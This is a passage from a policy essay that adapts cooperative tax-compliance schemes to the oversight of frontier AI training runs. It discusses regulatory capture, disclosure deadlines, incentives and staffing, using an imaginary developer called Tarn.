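Rosenbacke and colleagues use Credit Suisse as a warning. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers and had expressed concerns about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Officials anywhere will hesitate to shut down a company they cannot easily replace, and the company will know this, although the case does not show that the Swiss regulator held back because of the bank's size.

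Close supervision of six companies also covers only what those companies control. Anderljung and colleagues warned that models can proliferate rapidly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can modify and run the model without belonging to any scheme.

### Dependence on developers for access and expertise

Tax officials learn their subject from public law and thousands of cases, but much of the knowledge needed to judge frontier training runs exists only inside the companies that carry them out. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect any supervisor to depend on the developer for access and for the expertise to interpret what it sees. This dependence creates a serious risk of regulatory capture, because an official who can't evaluate an explanation independently will tend to accept it, even without pressure.

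Anderljung and colleagues' paper shows how developers' expertise enters policy. It proposed registration and reporting requirements to give regulators "visibility" into frontier development. Seven of its 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. One of them, Miles Brundage, was at OpenAI in 2023 and had moved by 2025 to an institute that works on verifying and evaluating AI. The paper also argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, which suggests it was not simply an attempt to keep the government away. But readers could not easily separate the industry's knowledge from its interests.

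The movement of staff also has benefits, because a former developer employee may know which test a company could manipulate and which checkpoint to ask for. A long ban on hiring such people would leave the regulator with less expertise. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend fixed terms, declared interests and a cooling-off period between working for the supervisor and working for the developer. For officials who come from a developer, a narrower rule barring them from their former employer's cases would address much of the risk. With six developers, such an official could still help to supervise the other five. The cooling-off period would matter most for officials who leave, because the hope of a well-paid job could influence their decisions while they were still in office.

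In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same permanent access as an employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that access alone does not make an evaluator a supervisor, because the developer can choose who gets it and can end the arrangement. They propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own examiners. They judge a supervisor's independence by who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the pension. NASA applies a similar standard to its most safety-critical software, which is checked by a separate team with its own managers and budget.

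These rules would not remove the regulator's dependence on the company's expertise. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. A regulator that relies on a company's engineers needs its own engineers who can repeat a sample of the company's work. It should also keep good records, since the British settlement cases show that capture is hard to rule out afterwards without them.

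### David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training runs or releases. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

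The economic argument is sound because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Rules that cost $20 million a year to follow would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which he said was about one-hundredth of the level of leading models. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the largest developers absorb the fixed costs of oversight most easily. They think proportionate rules and shared supervisory services would shrink the gap but not close it.

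The threshold might not catch small custom models. A model with 100 billion parameters, for example, would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is far beyond what most businesses train for themselves. But many custom models are adapted from large ones. If the law counted the computing used to train the original model, a small company could cross the threshold with very little training of its own. Legislators could prevent this by counting only the new training.

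VandeHei and Allen note another reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This is true, but it conflicts with the promise that the rules will spare small companies. Advocates of regulation need to decide which models to cover, and accept either the burden on smaller developers or the gap in coverage.

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the charge of regulatory capture is premature, because Congress has passed none of these proposals. Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own work, which makes it a risky way to burden competitors. But a large developer might accept that risk if it expected to deal with the government better than smaller rivals could, so proposing strict rules doesn't prove good faith.

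Sacks has said that developers are responsible for making their technology safe, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic". His approach would leave less regulation for the industry to capture, but an industry can also benefit from having no rules, and officials would depend on what developers choose to tell them.

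Noah (2026) argues more convincingly in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. That is difficult in practice because, as Olson (2026) observes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Legislators can still use developers' technical evidence while asking people with no stake in the companies to set the thresholds and estimate the costs.

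They could also test the motive Sacks alleges by proposing that the state pay for smaller developers' assessments with a levy on the largest companies. A developer that mainly wanted safer models should be able to accept this, while one that wanted to burden its rivals would have good reason to object.

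## A disclosure scheme for one training run, step by step

Nobody appears to have proposed the tax model for overseeing frontier AI, so the scheme below is invented for illustration, using parts of the tax schemes.

Tarn, an imaginary developer, plans to train a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of data, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The main training will last 90 days and the later training another 45. The law in Tarn's home country lets a regulator demand a developer's records and test any model of this size, finished or not. Without such a law, a developer that stayed out of the scheme would face nothing comparable to a traditional audit.

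| Stage | Day reached | Tarn's report due | Regulator's reply due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | – | 60 days before the start | 30 days before the start |
| 25% of main training | 23 | 28 | 35 |
| 50% of main training | 45 | 50 | 57 |
| 75% of main training | 68 | 73 | 80 |
| End of main training | 90 | 95 | 102 |
| Halfway through later training | 113 | 118 | 125 |
| End of later training | 135 | 140 | 154 |

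### Entry tests

Dutch tax officials admit companies to cooperative compliance if they are willing to be open with officials and able to control their own tax affairs. Tarn shows that it is willing by answering questions about its previous run, and that it is able by producing a log of every large job on its chips, a written rule on who can pause a run, and the full test records of its last model. Officials check a sample of these, including tests in which nobody reported a problem.

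Tarn's test results should decide how closely officials check its reports, as the Australian ratings do, and not whether it can join the scheme. A tax authority can turn a careless company away and audit it like any other. But there are only six frontier developers, and if the regulator turned one away for failing the tests, it would know less about that company than about the others, despite being most worried about it.

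The regulator also needs a rule for which companies to invite. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Under that wording, a newcomer would not be covered until its first large run had begun.

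*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model. For example, the rules could cover any company that spent $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. A computing threshold for models can miss capable ones such as o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. A company-wide rule can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as poor vetting of staff.

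The spending test suits this scheme better, because a company meets it before a run begins. It would also spare most start-ups, which, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out, would find a complex certification process much harder than the largest companies would. But it would miss a developer that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, so the regulator should be able to invite companies that spend less. Once Tarn has joined the scheme, officials still have to look at each run separately.

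### The memorandum

Tarn and the regulator then sign a memorandum, as CAP members do with the IRS. CAP's memorandum covers a tax year, but this one should cover a single run, from the plan to the release, because some runs would span two calendar years. It should also bind the regulator to its deadlines, which the American memorandum does not. If the regulator missed a deadline, a court could then order it to reply, as it can under a Dutch covenant, but could not order it to reply in Tarn's favour.

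The memorandum names the employees who may speak to officials without asking a manager first. It also bars officials from sharing Tarn's plans with other developers, and allows them to use a disclosure to punish Tarn only if the disclosure was false or incomplete.

The two sides also have to agree how to count operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that would be awkward to settle in a statute, such as whether to count work that the developer repeats after a failure, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. In a memorandum, the two sides only have to settle them for one run. Tarn counts everything, including repeats. If a fault sets the run back from 55% to 45%, Tarn does not report the 50% stage again, but it must update the plan if the total looks likely to exceed the budget by more than a tenth.

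*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with high-level principles, overseeing closely how developers apply them, and writing more specific rules later. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at setting detailed rules, which seems right for now. Tarn's memorandum therefore sets exact deadlines but states the testing duty broadly, requiring Tarn to test for any ability that could cause serious harm. The plan then lists the tests.

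An industry body could write the standard terms instead. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes one modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the securities regulator. Congress would require large developers to join, and a new agency could overrule the body's decisions. The body could make minor changes, such as updating a test, with immediate effect, and it could pay market wages.

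In any voluntary scheme, a careful developer may lose business to a careless one outside it. Thomas's plan addresses this weakness, but it would give each member a seat on the board, and there might be only a dozen members. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power and wants strong independent directors on the board to offset it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

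A more practical problem with early disclosure is that Tarn would be sending its unreleased plans to a body run partly by its competitors. An industry body could help write tests, but a public regulator should receive the notices.

### The plan and the computing budget

A Dutch company raises a planned transaction when it expects the tax authority might disagree about the tax. Tarn sends its plan for every large run, whether or not it expects an objection, because neither side knows in advance which runs will cause trouble. The plan covers:

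- the purpose, size and data of the model, and the computing budget
- the location of the chips and their protection against theft
- the tests that Tarn will run at each stage
- the results it expects, as a range
- the results at which it will pause

For instance, Tarn expects the model to solve between 20% and 35% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through the main training, and promises to pause if it solves more than 50%. These ranges serve the same purpose as CAP's materiality thresholds, since they settle in advance which results are worth an official's time. Tarn could make the ranges so wide that no result would count as a surprise, so officials should compare them with Tarn's earlier forecasts and results.

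The regulator replies 30 days before training starts and judges only whether the tests, the security and the pause levels are good enough for a model of this kind. If it objects, Tarn may still go ahead, but the regulator gives no assurance.

Several rival designs would give the government a veto at this point. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a path in which developers first give notice of planned runs. Regulators would later require a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually they might have to approve each run, as they do with rocket launches. Under *Certified Safe* (2024), the developer and the regulator consult first, and training begins only with an approved plan.

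Dario Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 would also let the government block training runs. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that a risk assessment would be due whenever a company started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and that a defined procedure would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

A veto would prevent Tarn from ignoring a well-founded objection. But a company that needs permission will make the best case for its plan, and it has more to lose by listing its doubts than one that only wants an early opinion. An official who must approve a run will also be blamed if it goes wrong, and may ask for evidence that nobody can produce before training. It might make sense to require approval only for runs far larger than any before, and to rely on disclosure for the rest.

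Emergency powers cannot replace either. In October Anthropic confirmed that it had shown a draft bill to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a developer from releasing or using a model only where there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. ARI's emergency orders also require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A plan for a model that does not exist yet would almost never meet either test.

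Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, strongly criticizes both the draft bill's terms and Anthropic's decision to circulate it. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, answered that the bill did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because some of Amodei's ideas were too new.

### Reports during the run

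A CAP company reports a transaction within 30 days of completing it. A training run has nothing completed to report until it ends, so Tarn reports when the run reaches fixed shares of its planned operations and has five days to test each checkpoint.

ARI would instead have developers file confidential reports every quarter and report any material change within four business days, as companies listed on American stock exchanges do. These filings concern how far AI has taken over the developer's own research. Quarterly reports are reasonable for that, but they would be too slow for Tarn. If its 90-day run started just after a quarter began, the main training could be over before the next quarterly filing.

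ARI's four-day deadline is worth adopting for reports of unexpected results. Suppose the day-45 checkpoint solves 52% of the hacking tasks. This is above both the expected range and the pause level, so Tarn stops training and reports the result within four business days. If someone may have stolen the weights, or the model has acted outside its test environment, Tarn has 24 hours to report it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules triggered by a model's dangerous properties give developers a reason not to look for those properties. The fixed tests reduce this problem, because Tarn must run them and report the results even when it expects to find nothing. But Tarn could still run a test badly, or avoid testing for something that isn't on the list.

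Supervisors inside the company could notice that. Anthropic has begun working with embedded outside evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. He wanted evaluators to report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. ARI would use a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

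The scheme should include two examiners at Tarn who can read its test results and logs directly. They could see a strange result before a manager decided whether it was worth reporting. British customer compliance managers also get to know a company well, but they mostly work with what it tells them. Only written reports should count as disclosure. Otherwise, Tarn might later argue that the regulator knew about a problem because an examiner had attended a meeting.

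### The regulator's deadline and the written assurance

The IRS ordinarily gives itself 90 days to reach a view on a disclosed issue. At that pace, the answer to Tarn's first report would arrive on day 118, four weeks after the main training ends. Tarn's regulator has seven days to answer each report during the run and 14 days to answer the last one. It can meet these deadlines only if it has prepared its tests in advance and can use Tarn's checkpoints immediately.

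A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework under which developers could release a model if the government's testing centre had not finished in time. The strength of the requirement would then depend on the centre's staffing. ARI would instead halt further development or deployment while the two sides dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. That is safer, but it could let a slow or hostile regulator stall a company.

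What happens when the regulator is late could depend on Tarn's results. If they are within the expected range, training continues without an assurance for that stage. If Tarn has paused training, it stays paused for up to seven days after its report, and the regulator must issue a formal order to extend the pause. ARI's blueprint has a suitable limit for such orders, since its emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them.

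In the hacking example, officials repeat the test and get a similar score. They ask Tarn to tighten access to the weights and to add a test at 60% of the run. Tarn agrees, and training resumes. The regulator then gives it a written assurance that:

- the agreed tests and safeguards are adequate until the next report
- officials will not demand further tests before then without new evidence
- Tarn will face no regulatory penalty for the matters it disclosed

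The assurance depends on full and true disclosure, as a high rating from the Australian Taxation Office does, and it does not certify that the model is safe. The regulator could also reopen the assurance if later training gave the model new abilities, though Tarn could still rely on the promise about penalties.

After the later training, only Tarn's testers may use the model until the regulator replies on day 154. Some developers might readily accept this wait. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Tarn's restriction is broader because it covers all internal use except testing.

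### Grounds for withdrawal

When a company in CAP breaks the terms, the IRS meets with it, sends a written notice, and gives it 30 days to fix the problem. Thirty days is a third of Tarn's main training, so Tarn gets two business days to correct a late or incomplete report. The regulator can remove Tarn from the scheme immediately for hiding a test result, falsifying a log, starting an undeclared run, or punishing an employee who spoke to officials.

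CAP's memorandum also allows the IRS to expel taxpayers who appeal frequently. Tarn's should not include a similar rule, because the science is unsettled and the regulator needs developers to say when they think the regulator is wrong.

Once removed from the scheme, Tarn is no longer guaranteed replies from the regulator by a deadline, and it faces formal demands for records, followed by full testing before release. It keeps its protection for what it disclosed truthfully as a member. Otherwise the regulator could threaten to expel Tarn and then punish it using its own reports, and other developers who noticed might disclose less.

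HMRC's unused special measures suggest that the regulator also needs sanctions it is willing to apply. The regulator could start by asking for reports twice as often. For serious breaches, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes civil penalties tied to worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. Belfield would go further and let only developers that accept oversight accumulate the advanced chips needed for a frontier run. Losing access to chips would stop Tarn from training at all, so officials might hesitate to use this sanction for the same reason they hesitate to close a large bank.

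The United States has no law of the kind this scheme assumes, and may not get one soon. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto AI regulation even after Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Developers could leave a voluntary pilot at any time. It could still be useful because, as Anderljung and colleagues argued, self-regulatory schemes can help build the infrastructure that formal regulation needs.

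### Choosing the rewards

Cooperative compliance schemes in tax mainly offer companies certainty and lighter checks. An AI regulator can't safely offer much of either, so it needs other ways to reward developers. The main candidates are faster review, protection from penalties for disclosed matters, and limited protection from lawsuits.

Suppose Tarn gets the alarming hacking result and considers hiding it. The figures in this example are invented. If Tarn discloses the result, it must pause until the regulator replies, and each day of the pause costs $5 million. If Tarn hides the result, it has a 20% chance of being discovered and fined $300 million, an average cost of $60 million. Without protection, disclosure would also carry a 10% chance of the same penalty.

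| Average cost to Tarn, in $ million | Disclosure, reply in 14 days | Disclosure, reply in 7 days | Hiding the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Penalty without protection | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total without protection | 100 | 65 | 60 |
| Total with protection | 70 | 35 | 60 |

Disclosure is cheaper than hiding the result only when Tarn gets both a fast reply and protection. Even with both, hiding the result would be cheaper if the chance of discovery fell to 10%, because it would then cost only $30 million. A real company would also consider its reputation and its conscience, but the regulator shouldn't count on those.

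The protection from penalties should cover only the disclosed fact. ARI similarly proposes that no developer face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, or for its own filing errors if it corrects them in good faith. If Tarn reported that it had broken a security rule, the regulator could still make it fix the problem and pause the run until it did.

Protection from lawsuits is a bigger step. Thomas describes SB 813, a pending Californian bill that would give liability benefits to AI companies verified by licensed private bodies. Under a related idea, private governance, companies would get a liability shield by joining a certified body. If one member's safety lapse led to the body losing its certificate, all its members could lose the shield. This would give companies a reason to choose a strict body, though peer pressure would be weak in a body with few members.

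A liability shield would give up claims belonging to people the model has harmed, who had no part in the agreement, whereas a tax authority that waives a penalty gives up the state's own money. The shield would also weaken one of the few pressures on developers that do not depend on the regulator's competence. ARI rejects any immunity or safe harbour, which seems the better choice for a new scheme with untested checks.

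A narrower rule might remove much of the fear of disclosure. Courts could refuse to accept Tarn's report to the regulator as proof of fault, but victims could still prove the same facts from Tarn's ordinary records and witnesses. Without such a rule, Tarn's lawyers would probably edit every report with a future lawsuit in mind.

AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* suggests other rewards, including tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and prestige. Preferential purchasing could be a strong incentive, but it would make the government depend on the companies it supervises. Prestige costs the government little but could give members the kind of leverage Goldman Sachs had over HMRC.

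### How many officials it would take

CAP provides a starting point for estimating how many people the scheme would need, because the inspector general measured CAP's staff time. Six developers doing three large runs each a year would produce 18 cases. At CAP's average of 2,911 hours per case, these would take about 52,400 hours, or 29 people working 1,800 hours a year. Belfield expected each company to do only one or two frontier runs a year, which would require 10 to 19 people. New staff would be slower, and at the 4,348 hours that CAP cases took in fiscal 2007, the 18 runs would require about 43 people.

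Testing an AI model could take officials far more work than reviewing a subsidiary's sale. Unlike the sale, Tarn's model keeps changing while officials examine it, so each checkpoint needs new tests. Officials also have to invent many of the tests and investigate whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that they prompted it badly.

A rough estimate can start from the risks that ARI wants developers to cover:

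- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

If each run needs two specialists for each of these areas and two more for computing and security, its team would have 12 people. Tarn's case is open for about seven months, from the plan to the final reply, so 18 such cases a year would mean 10 or 11 open at any time. The regulator would need about 126 people, not counting managers and lawyers, which is more than four times the CAP-based figure.

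This estimate could be too high, since one biologist might cover several runs, or too low, since developers may train at the same time and, with a seven-day deadline, one run cannot wait for another to be reviewed. The ten officials per developer suggested earlier, 60 in all, fall between the two estimates.

AI may reduce the work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. Tarn could use them to prepare reports, and officials could use them to run standard tests and search logs for gaps. Officials would still have to interpret strange results, and they should avoid using Tarn's models to check Tarn.

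If each official costs $500,000 a year, including equipment, 29 people would cost $14.5 million a year and 126 would cost $63 million. The American testing centre gets $10 million a year. A levy to raise the $63 million would charge each developer $10.5 million, about the cost of two days of Tarn's pause. Recruitment may be harder than funding. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory, which could help a regulator compete with developers for staff.

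### Safeguards against a captured or careless regulator

**Rotation.** ARI would require examination teams to rotate and would restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they examine. The regulator could replace a third of Tarn's team each year, so that nobody stayed longer than three years and most members always knew the company. Replacing the whole team at once would lose much of that knowledge. The two examiners inside Tarn should move sooner, perhaps after 18 months, because they spend every day with its staff.

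**Separate approvers.** The officials who talk to Tarn recommend an assurance, and a panel that has never negotiated with the company decides whether to give it. HMRC adopted a similar separation for large settlements after Hartnett approved deals he had negotiated himself. HMRC's boards can take weeks, but this panel has to decide within the seven-day deadline, so some of its members must always be on call. If the panel overrules the officials, both record their reasons.

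**Random deep checks.** A second team examines some runs from the raw records. Before seeing the first team's answer, it repeats tests, compares the logs with the chips' actual use, interviews employees without their managers, and decides whether it would have given each assurance. HMRC checks a random 10% of its large business cases, but 10% of 18 runs a year would be fewer than two. If each run instead has a one-in-three chance of selection, the second team would examine about six a year. A developer with three runs a year would then have about a 30% chance of having none examined in any one year, and about a 9% chance over two years.

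The regulator should draw the lot for each run separately. If it chose one run per developer each year, a company would know after the first check that its remaining runs that year would not be checked. The regulator should also keep the result secret until the run ends, so that Tarn cannot prepare special records. At 4,000 hours each, six deep checks would take another 13 people.

**Published results.** Tarn's plans and test questions have to stay secret while the model is in training, but the regulator should report on its own performance every year. It should publish how many plans and unexpected results it received, how often it replied on time, how many assurances it refused or reopened, and how often the second team disagreed with the first. With only six developers, the regulator could not safely publish a table of ratings as the Australian Taxation Office does. It could publish its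 findings on a run after the model's release, with dangerous details removed. If Tarn never releases the model, the regulator should still publish them after a fixed period, perhaps two years, because otherwise a developer could keep an embarrassing run secret by using the model only internally.
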